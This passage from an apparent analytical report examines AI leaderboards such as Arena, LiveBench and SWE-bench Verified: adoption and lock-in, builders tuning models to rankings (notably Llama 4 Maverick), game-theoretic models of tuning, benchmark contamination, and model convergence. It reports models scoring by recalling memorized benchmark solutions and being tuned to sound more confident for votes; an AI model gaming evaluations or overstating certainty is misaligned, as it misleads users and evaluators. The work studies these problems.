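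OpenRouter probably attracts developers who switch models more often than most. It exists to make switching easy, and its main customers are app developers, many of them at young companies. A bank that has spent a year getting approval for one model will switch less readily.

Models also hold the top test scores for less time than they used to. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led the Artificial Analysis index for roughly a year, but from 2024 onward the lead changed more often. By the autumn of 2026 it could change within weeks. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, and by November 17 it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. Only selected users had access to Gemini 4 Carbon at the time, so most developers could not have adopted it in response to the ranking.

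A ranking like this can cause herding without lock-in, because adopters who follow it all switch models when the leader changes. They would switch repeatedly and test less. Suppose a company needs two weeks to test a model properly, and each model stays in first place for three weeks. When the company finishes testing, the model has one week left in first place. The company can either ignore small changes at the top or skip the tests to keep up.

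### Users who stay

Some groups of users stay with a model much longer than others. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) grouped OpenRouter's users by the month they first used a model, then counted how many were active in each later month. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later. The figure was similar for those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, but people who started in later months left sooner.

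Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. In their explanation, the first model that can do a particular job wins the customers who need it done. Those customers build their software around the model and have little reason to switch to a later one that does the job equally well. GPT-4o mini had one such group, which began using it in July 2024, and everyone who started later soon left. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never had a group that stayed.

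The Llama 4 case is a small piece of evidence that a high leaderboard rank does not lock in users. Sadeghi and colleagues recount that, before the release, Meta entered a chat-tuned version on Arena that differed substantially from the model people could download. The Arena result may have brought attention, but it did not produce lasting users on OpenRouter.

High retention may have causes other than lock-in. The people who try a model in its first month may be more committed than those who come later, or the model may just suit them well. Some people left DeepSeek's models and came back a few months later, which Aubakirova and colleagues take as a sign that they had tried the alternatives and preferred DeepSeek. That is plausible, but the records don't show why they came back. The records also count anyone who was active at all as retained, so a company that had moved 95% of its work elsewhere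 would still be included. The researchers work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, which both have a commercial interest in this market.

Large companies give more direct evidence of inertia. Wang and colleagues report that many of OpenAI's customers still used its older models, often because they had adopted them early and the models continued to "work well enough". The Waterloo interviewees also kept using a model in later projects once they had found a satisfactory one. They may be missing a better one without noticing.

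Switching has also become harder for some uses. Developers can often change the model behind a simple question-and-answer chatbot with little work. But an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and a company may have written pages of instructions tailored to one model. Changing the model can affect every later step, so the company has to check the whole process again. One executive told Wang and colleagues in the 2025 survey that this could take a lot of engineering time.

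Other figures suggest that buyers are not committing to one provider. In the 2026 survey, 81% of companies were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. TechRadar's *OpenAI continues to dominate AI landscape among developers* reports that 656 app builders surveyed by Vercel, a web application host, used two providers on average, and that 60% had changed providers.

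Firms that use several models may still rely mostly on one. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where more than half of the firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the rest put over 90% of their usage into a single model, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that they were experimenting with the others. But Azure offered few models from OpenAI's main rivals at the time, so its records would overstate how much a firm relied on one model if the firm also bought Claude through Amazon.

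### What downloads can show

Download records cover a longer period, but they are a poor measure of who stays with a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traces 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share fell after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted. Downloads became more concentrated again in 2025, when the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14% of downloads of recent models.

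A market can be concentrated without anyone being locked in, as when one model has half the market every year but it is a different model each time. Here the leading model makers did change, from American companies to hobbyists and then increasingly to Chinese companies.

Old models can seem popular because software keeps downloading them automatically. Whenever the developers of vLLM, a program for running AI models, test a change to their code, the test downloads a small model called OPT-125M, which hardly anybody uses for anything else. Hugging Face counts at most one download per user, per model, per day, which only partly solves the problem.

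The study's main analysis therefore counts a download only if the model was less than a year old. This better shows what people are newly adopting, but it excludes anyone who has stayed with a model for longer than a year, including some real users, such as a company whose search engine still runs on a model from 2021. When the researchers removed the age limit, old models counted for much more, but concentration still fell and then rose in 2025, so that trend looks reliable. The amount of long-term use remains uncertain.

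Adapted models also make it hard to count a model's downloads. Many people download a copy that someone else has compressed to run on an ordinary computer or trained further for a special purpose. One group that repackages models, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of recent downloads. If people download a base model 100 times and its adapted copies 900 times, the base model has either 100 downloads or 1,000, depending on whether the copies are counted. In some analyses, *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits the original with downloads of its copies, which can make a model's influence seem to last longer than people's use of the model itself.

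*The ATOM Report* (2026) compares downloads of open models with their OpenRouter usage and Arena ratings, because downloads don't show which models people run. OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most-used open models each month, so a company whose customers spread their usage over many versions may be missing from the usage data.

### Lock-in to a model, a provider or a ranking

An adopter is locked in if they keep using something they would not choose if they were starting today. One way to test for this is to compare new customers with existing ones, provided that the two groups have similar needs. If 60% of new customers choose model B but only 20% of existing customers use it, many existing customers are probably staying with an older choice out of habit or because switching is expensive. None of the studies of AI models made the comparison in this form.

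People can also be locked in to a provider even if they change models often. After each new Claude Sonnet came out, many users of the previous one switched to it, while usage of other companies' models hardly changed. Among programmers on OpenRouter, successive versions of Claude held first place until xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 overtook them.

Loyalty to a provider would make rank at the time of first choice more important. A company that chooses a provider because its model ranked first by luck in March may still be buying from it two years later, long after that model is gone. I think this is the most plausible way for an arbitrary ranking to have a lasting effect. But the large swings in providers' shares on OpenRouter show that loyalty has limits, and programmers may have stayed with Claude because it was the best for their work.

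An adopter can also depend on a single ranking. A company that switches to Arena's top model every month avoids being locked in to any model or provider, but the errors that Arena's voters share affect all its choices.

There is little evidence on how common this habit is. Buyers name LM Arena as one of their filters, but the surveys don't track the same people over time, so we don't know whether buyers change which sources they consult. The habit would amount to lock-in if adopters kept using a ranking after learning that another one better predicted results on their own work.

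### An experiment that could settle it

A correlation between rank and usage can't show that one causes the other. Good models tend to rank high and attract users, so rank and usage would be correlated even if nobody read a leaderboard. Publicity also contributes to the correlation, since a famous company's new model gets attention from both voters and customers.

Near ties on Arena offer a partial solution, because a few new votes can swap two models' positions when neither model has changed. Researchers could collect many such swaps, leave out any that coincided with a release or a price change, and check whether daily usage on OpenRouter shifted toward the model that moved up. This would take little effort because the data already exist, but it would not cover the private deals and direct purchases that account for much of the market.

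Demirer and colleagues say the ideal experiment for their question would give some users access to a model and withhold it from others. That would show which models people treat as substitutes. To measure the effect of rank, researchers would need the test proposed earlier for nearly tied models, which randomizes only the order people see.

A service such as OpenRouter could run this experiment with companies that are about to choose a model. Each company would first supply a sample of its own work, and the researchers would privately score two closely ranked models on it. Two groups of companies would then see opposite rankings of the two models, and a third would see both models in random order with no ranks or scores. The service would record which models each company tested, which it chose and which it was still using three and six months later.

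If companies chose a model more often when they saw it ranked first, the ranking would have influenced their choice. If companies that saw ranks ran fewer tests than those that didn't, the ranking would have replaced some private information. There would be lock-in if companies steered toward the model that did worse on their own work were still using it six months later, while the others had moved to the better one. The researchers would have to assign each ranking to whole companies, because colleagues who saw different rankings would discuss them.

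The experiment would need to be large. Suppose 10% of companies choose a model when it is ranked second and 12% choose it when it is ranked first. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 3,800 companies in each group. If the difference shrinks to one percentage point after six months, it would need about 14,700 in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

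## How model builders train for rankings, and what scores then mean

Model builders compete for high leaderboard rankings whether or not those rankings change what companies adopt, and building a better model is only one way to rank higher.

### Three ways to raise a score

A builder can improve a model's real ability, so that it does better on the ranked tasks and on similar work elsewhere. The builder can also tune the model to what the ranking rewards, for example by teaching it the answer format a test expects or the tone voters like. Or the builder can train the model on the test itself, or on questions so similar that learning their answers amounts to learning the test's answers.

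In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) call this kind of tuning "training on the test task" and distinguish it from training on the test's own questions. They point out that training on the test task is hard to detect and that benchmark rules often don't forbid it.

In principle, fresh tests can distinguish real ability, tuning and memorized answers, though some cases are hard to classify in practice. Real ability should carry over to new questions in any format. Tuning should carry over to new questions of the same type but not much further, and memorized answers help only with the questions memorized.

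Arena voters like tables, especially when they are looking for information, as Caoui (2025) found in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*. If a builder teaches its model to put comparisons into tables, the change could be a gain in ability or tuning for votes, since a table does help someone compare five phone plans. It is more clearly tuning if the model starts using tables for everything.

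Training on last month's Arena prompts falls between tuning and training on the test. It teaches a model what visitors tend to ask, but visitors also submit some of the same prompts again word for word.

The border between ability and training on the test can be just as unclear. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a programming task based on Django, a tool for building websites. Hidden tests checked for an option called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the option around version 4.1, and used it. That knowledge is useful to anyone who works with Django, but here it also revealed what the hidden tests would check.

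### Two builders with ten units of effort

Suppose two equally good builders each have 10 units of effort. A unit spent on ability adds 1 to the model's score and 1 to its usefulness. Each builder can instead spend up to 4 of the 10 units on style, and each of those adds 3 to the score and nothing to usefulness.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Usefulness of A | Usefulness of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
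| Neither tunes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only A tunes | 18 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Both tune | 18 | 18 | 6 | 6 |

If only one builder tunes for the ranking, it wins 18 to 10. If both tune, they tie again, and their models are 40% less useful to users.

Whether this happens depends on how much first place is worth. Suppose it is worth 20 units of usefulness to a builder, and tied builders split the prize. Tuning then raises a builder's total from 20 to 26 if the rival doesn't tune, and from 10 to 16 if the rival does. The builders are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where both tune and end up with 16 each, although they would have had 20 each if neither had tuned.

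A smaller prize can produce an endless race. With a prize of 6, each builder gets 13 if neither tunes. If one moves a unit from ability to style, it wins by 12 points to 10 and gets 15. The rival then does better by moving two units, and they keep overtaking each other until one has moved all four. The other could then only tie, which isn't worth the lost usefulness, so it moves all its units back to ability. The leader now needs only one unit of style to win, so it moves the other three back to ability, and the race starts again.

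The ranking's organizer could try to make style count for less. In this example, halving its effect isn't enough, because a builder that tunes still wins by 12 points to 10. Tuning stops being an advantage only when a unit of style adds less than 1 point, so the organizer would have to remove more than two-thirds of the effect.

### When the ranking still reflects quality

Chen and colleagues studied this kind of race for any number of builders. In their model, the organizer of a benchmark first announces how it will test the models. Builders know how good everyone's model is, and each chooses how much benchmark-specific training to add. Builder i's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of that effort, e_i:

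$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

They assume that a better model scores higher with the same amount of extra training, and that each further step of training helps less than the last but takes at least as many resources. They also assume that the better model needs less extra training to reach a target score, and that this saving doesn't shrink as the target rises.

The race may not have an equilibrium, a state in which no builder can gain by changing its own effort alone. If it does, the equilibrium must rank the models by quality. Suppose a weaker model outranked a stronger one. The stronger model's builder could reach the weaker model's score with no more effort than the weaker model's builder spends to stay there. If the position is worth that effort to one builder, it is worth it to the other, so the stronger model's builder would increase its effort and the state would not be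 an equilibrium.

In that order, the builder in last place gains nothing from tuning, so it stops. The builder above it is then ahead without tuning, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each builder up to the top. The only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody tunes.

That state lasts only if no builder can profit by overtaking the model just above. Where e_r is now the extra training that the model in place r would need to do so, the condition for every place below first is:

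$$c(e_r) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r$$

If this fails anywhere in the ranking, there is no equilibrium. Builders have a reason to keep retuning, as in the example with a prize of 6, and the order on any given day may not match the models' quality.

The condition is most likely to fail where scores are close together or where the reward jumps between one place and the next. The pressure is at the top if only first place earns a reward, and between fifth and sixth place if buyers shortlist the top five. Rewards that decline smoothly from place to place create less pressure everywhere.

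Scores are often close, so a small gain can move a model up several places, whether or not the gain came from better programming. LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't memorize them, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 ninth for coding in August 2026, with 81.45 points. Another company, Abacus.AI, had trained its own version of Kimi K3, which ranked fifth with 82.47 points, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026).

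Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the organizer gives every model the same benchmark-specific training before testing it. This reduces the advantage of builders who prepared heavily, and because extra training helps less and less, a builder needs a lot of it to overtake a competitor.

They illustrated this with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without shared training, one model could overtake another with 18 extra training steps. After 3,000 shared steps of eight examples each, overtaking would take at least 384,668 extra steps. That estimate extends fitted curves to more than a hundred times the training they ran, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. They also used a model's size as a stand-in for its quality, and tested only one family of models.

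Tune-before-test requires the organizer to train every model, which a company with a proprietary model may not allow. It also doesn't show how a model performs without extra training, which adopters need to know if they will use the model as it is. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang et al.) found that shared training makes rankings on different benchmarks agree more, but it still considers direct testing useful for judging models that are ready to deploy.

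The theory also treats each model's quality as fixed, so it leaves out what builders could have done with the effort they spent on tuning. When the two equally good builders in the ten-unit example both tune, they are correctly ranked as tied, but their models are worse than they could have been.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of tuning for a leaderboard is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025. In its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

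People who downloaded Maverick got a different version. Arena ranked that version below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

Arena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on April 8, it said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect". Arena thought Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters, and it changed its rules to prevent the same confusion. According to AINews, Meta's spokesperson called the entry "a chat optimized version we experimented with" and said it also did well on Arena.

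heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that Arena's rules had not specifically forbidden customized versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers of the leaderboard weren't told that the result didn't apply to the model they could download.

In the published battles, the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Users noticed that the downloadable version lacked this style. The two versions came from the same company at almost the same time, so the drop of about 30 places is good evidence that post-training can greatly change a model's rank. Style may not explain the whole drop, because Meta may have changed other things too.

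### What voters like besides substance

Caoui estimated the effect of style more generally, using about 85,000 English-language votes on Arena from mid-2024 and mid-2025. He estimated how each feature of an answer affected its chance of winning, separately from the effect of which model wrote it.

The table converts his main estimates into percentages. It assumes that two answers are identical except for one change, and that an average voter prefers one of them. Without the change, each answer would win 50% of the time.

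| Change to one answer | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 tokens longer | 67% |
| Comes from a model with 10 more points on a test-based intelligence index | 58% |
| Includes a table | 55% |
| Has 26 more passages in bold | 53% |
| Includes an emoji | 52% |
| Has a positive tone instead of a neutral one | 51% |
| Sounds tentative instead of neutral | 45% |
| Has a negative tone instead of a neutral one | 42% |

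Length has the largest effect in the table, but Caoui warns that longer answers also tend to be more complete, so his estimate combines voters' preference for length with their preference for completeness. His estimates also imply that about a quarter of voters would prefer the shorter answer. The penalty for sounding tentative gives builders a reason to make a model sound surer than it should.

Some skills help only with certain prompts. For every kind of prompt, voters favored models that scored high on knowledge tests, but models with high coding scores tended to win less often on many writing and casual prompts. Caoui suggests that improving a model's coding may make it less fluent in other tasks.

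Between the two periods, the average model answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens, and the number of passages in bold nearly tripled. The share of answers with emojis rose from 2% to 15%, and the share with tables from 2% to 10%. One would expect these changes if builders were training for votes, but their own customers may also have wanted them. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o because many users preferred its style.

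The ten-unit example gives style no value, which is too harsh if people enjoy a model's style. Caoui estimates that better capabilities produced 61% of the improvement for the average user between July 2024 and July 2025, and features such as tone and formatting produced the rest. For coding, capabilities produced 71%. But he calculates these benefits from the same votes, so he counts whatever people pick as good for them, even a confident answer that turned out to be wrong.

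Arena's style control tries to correct for some of this by adding a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form, where s is a model's strength, x measures the style of its answer and γ is the effect of style on voters:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (s_A - s_B) + \gamma\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B. The natural log of its odds of winning is then 0.405, which is a lead of about 70 points on Arena's scale. If A's longer answers account for 0.3 of that 0.405, its lead after adjusting for length is only about 18 points, and it should win about 53% of votes between answers of equal length.

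Adjusting scores for length and formatting can correct too much or too little. Some long answers deserve to win because they cover more, and correcting for length takes away part of that credit. But the formula can correct only for features that somebody has measured, so a builder that can no longer gain votes with bold text could try flattery instead.

Caoui's correction for style seems to lower the experimental Maverick's estimated appeal considerably. The corrected estimate appears to be below that of Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, although voters judged the two models in different years and against different rivals. It still appears to be above that of the downloadable Maverick, which suggests that the features Caoui measured don't explain the whole gap between the two versions.

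### Who rewards a high rank

Google and xAI have cited Arena results in announcements, as Caoui notes, and Meta put its Arena score in the launch message for Llama 4. This shows that companies think a high rank is good publicity, but it doesn't show how many customers a high rank brings.

Investors may also reward high scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes funders as allocating money according to benchmark scores, market adoption, media coverage and past incidents, and builders as adjusting their training in response to scores. It doesn't measure how much an extra point is worth. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) cites a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Chan's *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (2026), for the point that leaderboards can influence how companies develop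 models.

If investors do rely on scores, tuning makes it harder for them to judge how useful a model is. An investor who sees a score of 18 in the ten-unit example can't tell whether the builder has 10 units of effort and tunes, or has 18 units and doesn't. The model's usefulness is 6 in the first case and 18 in the second. A cautious investor would discount both scores, which penalizes the builder that didn't tune and gives it a reason to start tuning.

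People can also bet on rankings. Kalshi, an exchange for trading on future events, has a contract on which company's model will lead LiveBench's coding ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026. In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led by about two points, and traders were offering almost 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if Anthropic wins. 商傳媒 reported that a panel of eight forecasters gave Anthropic a 35% chance and OpenAI 36.7%, largely because either company could release a new model before the deadline.

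When people bet on a leaderboard ranking, corrections made after the contract's deadline don't count, so a mistaken score could decide which traders get paid. Because the money goes to traders, the contract gives model builders little reason to tune their models for the ranking, beyond whatever attention it attracts, unless a company or its staff are betting.

Small leads also seem to bring less benefit than they used to. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with almost the same headline scores. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for his course on post-training, argues that these scores "settled nothing about which model to use", and that people found the important differences by using the models. If customers agree, the reward for a one-point lead should shrink. But a small, unknown company may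 still need a high rank to get anyone to try its model.

### When a public target helps

Training for a ranking can also make models better. A builder whose model ranks twelfth in math and second in everything else learns where more effort might help. If the math questions resemble those customers ask, improving the model's math helps customers too.

Builders do seem to respond to rankings. Raman and colleagues found in Arena data that companies improved more in the categories where they were behind their competitors. Some of this could be chance, since a model that scored low in one category through bad luck will usually do better next time. And because the gains are measured in votes, they could reflect tuning for votes as well as ability. A stronger test would check whether a builder that caught up in Arena's coding category also caught up on programming tasks it had never seen, with results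 not judged by appearance.

Image recognition is a more reassuring precedent. Researchers competed for years on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that its rankings carried over well to other sets of images. But ImageNet came with a fixed set of training data, while builders of language models choose their own, which gives them far more room to prepare for a particular test.

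A test can be worth having even if it doesn't stay useful forever. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two of the research group's staff, discusses why models reaching the top of a benchmark's scale is less alarming than it seems, and how AI can help people make new benchmarks faster. The danger is greater when people keep citing an old benchmark after its scores have stopped tracking ability.

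### How SWE-bench Verified lost its meaning

SWE-bench Verified was useful for about a year and a half. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after experienced programmers had removed flawed problems from an earlier version. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the company needed a more reliable measure of how well models could do software work on their own, partly to track risks.

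Model builders were soon reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in most major releases. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing a solution, for example by requiring a specific function name that wasn't in the description. Others checked for features that the description didn't include.

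This amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. To score higher, a model would have to pass flawed tests, either by guessing what they required or by having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

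OpenAI then looked for signs that models had seen the problems in training. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some original solutions or descriptions word for word. Gemini recited details of one description and its solution after seeing only the problem's ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

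All of this could have happened without anyone cheating. The projects are public, and companies routinely train on public code, so a builder that never thought about the benchmark could still have trained its model on the answers. The benchmark could then lose its value as a measure without anyone aiming at it, unlike in the usual cases of Goodhart's law.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and urged other builders to do the same. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people use. But it published examples of flawed tests and of models reciting answers, and Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

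OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's checks found some leaked material there too, but less of it, and no model could reproduce a complete solution. Part of that benchmark is public, so more of it may leak. The company also plans to invest in tests that experts write privately. These are harder to train on, but they cost more to make, and outsiders can't inspect them for flaws like those its reviewers found in SWE-bench Verified.

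## Whether shared rankings make models and research alike

If builders all train for the same rankings, their models could become alike in overall quality or in what they are good and bad at. Adopters should mostly welcome equal quality, because it gives them more models to choose from. Shared strengths and weaknesses are more worrying, because if every model fails at the same tasks, trying a second one doesn't help.

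Raman and colleagues use "monoculture" for models with the same profile of strengths and weaknesses, whatever their overall quality. They measure the similarity of two profiles by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose model A scores 8 in math and 4 in writing. Model B scores 4 in math and 2 in writing, half as high as A in each, so the two have the same profile and a cosine of 1. Model C scores 4 in math and 8 in writing. It has the same total as A but a very different profile, and their cosine is 0.8.

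The leading models on Arena have become closer in quality, while developers have kept some of their distinct strengths. It is much less clear that rankings contributed to either outcome.

### Why builders might specialize

Raman and colleagues treat leaderboard competition as a contest in which each builder decides how much to invest in each skill. A builder's payoff is its average win rate against the others, minus the cost of its investment. Where θ_ik is builder i's ability at skill k, w_k is the weight the ranking gives that skill, σ converts a lead into a chance of winning, and x_i is the builder's total investment, the payoff is:

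$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) - c(x_i)$$

Builders differ in how much ability they get from a given investment. If two builders are identical in this respect, there is an equilibrium in which they invest the same way and their models have the same profile. If they are similar, their models' profiles will be similar too, as long as small differences between builders don't cause large changes in everyone's investments. Similar profiles are a real possibility for companies that hire each other's staff and train on much the same text.

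Comparative advantage works against this convergence. In the paper's example, two builders compete on two equally weighted skills, and each is strong in the skill where the other is weak. A builder gains log(1 + x) units of ability from investing x in its strong skill, and a quarter as much from investing x in its weak one. Each unit of investment costs 1/18 of the value of winning every vote.

In equilibrium, each builder invests one unit in its strong skill and nothing in its weak one. It wins two-thirds of the votes on its strong skill and a third of those on its weak one. Investing slightly more in the strong skill would return 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost. The first investment in the weak skill would return only 1/36 per unit, so neither builder has a reason to invest in it.

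Each builder would still ignore its weak skill as long as it was no more than half as productive there as in its strong skill. If both builders were fully productive in both skills, each would invest 1.25 units in each skill and their models would be identical.

Two companies could use quite different data and methods and still build models with the same strengths, because the ranking rewards those strengths most. In another of the paper's examples, the ranking gives one skill 65% of the weight. One builder invests only in its second input and the other only in its first, but both mainly produce the heavily weighted skill, and their profiles are almost exactly parallel.

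### What a win rate rewards

Donahue and Raghavan (2026) are less optimistic in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*. In the first part of their analysis, a new builder can freely divide a fixed amount of ability among tasks. Users choose a model separately for each task and usually pick the better one.

In their example, an existing model has an ability of 5 on each of two tasks, so users get a total value of 10. The table shows what happens when a second model enters, either a weak one with 8 units of ability to split between the tasks or a strong one with 12. The win rates are Donahue and Raghavan's, and the other columns follow from their formulas.

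| New model's ability on the two tasks | Its average win rate | Its weighted win rate, summed over both tasks | Value users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 27% | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 8 and 0 | 48% | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 12.0 | 17.0 |

A weak builder wins more votes by specializing, while a strong one wins more by spreading its ability evenly across tasks. Users are better off with a specialist in both cases, but the strong builder has no reason to provide one. A model that already wins 99% of the votes on a task gains almost nothing by getting better at it, even though its users would benefit.

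The weighted win rate multiplies the chance that users pick a model by the value of its answer. Under this rule, the strong builder does better with 12 and 0 than with 6 and 6. A leaderboard could apply it by asking voters to rate answers from 1 to 10 as well as choose between them.

Two builders have an even stronger incentive to make their models alike when each can make small improvements to an existing model. If a model wins a share p of the votes on a task, a slight improvement gains it votes in proportion to p(1 − p). Suppose model A wins 90% of the votes on coding and 50% on writing, and model B wins the other 10% and 50%. For both models, the formula gives 0.09 for coding and 0.25 for writing, so both builders would gain more votes by improving writing. Donahue and Raghavan prove that two builders maximizing their win rates always rank the tasks in the same order, although users would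 benefit most if they ranked them in opposite orders.

Weighting encourages builders to improve on different tasks if they are already specialized enough. It can do worse than the plain win rate only if one model is so far behind on both tasks that improving it would hurt users, because they would choose it by mistake more often.

The effect looks smaller when scores have a ceiling. Donahue and Raghavan simulated a new model entering a market of three weak ones, using MT-Bench-101, which scores models from 0 to 10 on each of 13 tasks. The new model had a budget of 120 points across the tasks. Maximizing its win rate produced scores between 6.1 and 10 on every task, while maximizing its weighted win rate produced 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the other. Users gained substantially more from the second model, but the two would have had mostly similar scores.

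Specialist models also help only people willing to use several models. An adopter that uses the top model for everything would do badly with one that scores 12 and 0. Leaderboards ask voters to choose between answers partly because people are poor at giving numerical ratings, and builders might also be able to raise such ratings with flattery.

### What happened to 422 models

The two theories emphasize opposite forces, and Arena's records show signs of both. Raman and colleagues followed 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories, including coding, math and creative writing.

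The models became much closer in quality. From July 2024 to September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, over the 20th by 61%, and over the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the gaps didn't shrink only because a few companies released more models.

Some of this narrowing may have little to do with developers imitating each other. As more models enter, the tenth-best is likely to be closer to the best. Ratings would also move closer together if voters found it harder to tell good answers apart, even if the models still differed on difficult tasks.

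To compare profiles, the researchers took each builder's top model and subtracted its overall strength and the average level of each category. The remainder showed where each builder was unusually strong or weak. The average similarity between builders was −0.048, almost the same as the −0.051 they got by shuffling the builders at random.

This average is weaker evidence against monoculture than it appears. Subtracting the category averages removes whatever the builders have in common, and what is left has to average out to roughly zero. If every builder had neglected writing in favor of coding, this would count as a difference between the categories, and the builders' profiles would look just as varied.

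Google's and Meta's models tended to be stronger in creative writing and long conversations and weaker in coding and math. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were stronger at following instructions and handling longer queries. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either above expectations in every quarter or below them in every quarter. Random variation would almost never produce such a streak, but the quarters are not independent observations, because the same model often stayed on top for several of them.

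Differences between builders' profiles grew at first but have recently shrunk, though the profiles are not identical. This pattern held both for the full set and for the 14 builders present throughout, so newcomers don't explain it.

### Catching up, and who caused it

Builders tended fairly strongly to improve most where they were behind. When a builder released a new flagship model, its score typically rose 4.8 points more in a category where it had trailed its best rival by an extra 10 points. That closed about half of the extra gap, before counting any progress the rival made in the meantime. The estimate covers 106 releases by 12 builders, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the builders.

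Bad luck in the earlier rating accounts for little of this. The researchers split 116,257 Arena votes into random halves, rated the models on each half, and found that chance alone would make models seem to catch up by about 1 point for every 10. This estimate is rough because the votes came from only four months and three of the eight categories.

Once Raman and colleagues accounted for a builder's own previous score in a category, a stronger leader in that category did not predict a better new model. This weakens the case that builders chase whoever is on top. A company may find it easier to fix its worst weakness, and its customers would probably complain about that weakness even if nobody published a ranking.

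As quality converged, usage spread out. To measure this, the researchers used the effective number of models on OpenRouter, where s_m is model m's share of tokens:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_m s_m^2}$$

The effective number of models is 4 when four models have equal shares, but 1.9 when one has 70% and the others have 10% each. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of models grew 2.4-fold and the effective number of builders grew 2.7-fold.

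This is evidence against the other kind of monoculture, in which many adopters rely on the same model. People still mostly used models that did fairly well on Arena, and models within 150 points of the leader received 70% of tokens. But 150 points is a large gap, since a model that far behind should lose 70% of head-to-head votes against the leader. OpenRouter's totals also include requests for which software picked the model automatically, so some of the variety may not reflect anyone's choice.

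These trends don't isolate the effect of leaderboards, because the researchers had no comparison group of developers who competed without public rankings, and competition and technology were changing at the same time. The theory doesn't isolate that effect either, because it uses win rate to represent competition in general. Companies that competed only for customers and never looked at Arena could behave the same way.

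A new Arena category would offer a better test. Researchers could choose independent benchmarks in advance for the skill it ranks, along with benchmarks for similar skills that had no ranking of their own. If developers' progress sped up only in the newly ranked skill, the ranking would be the likely reason, unless Arena had added the category because demand for that skill was already growing.

### When competitors can see each other's work

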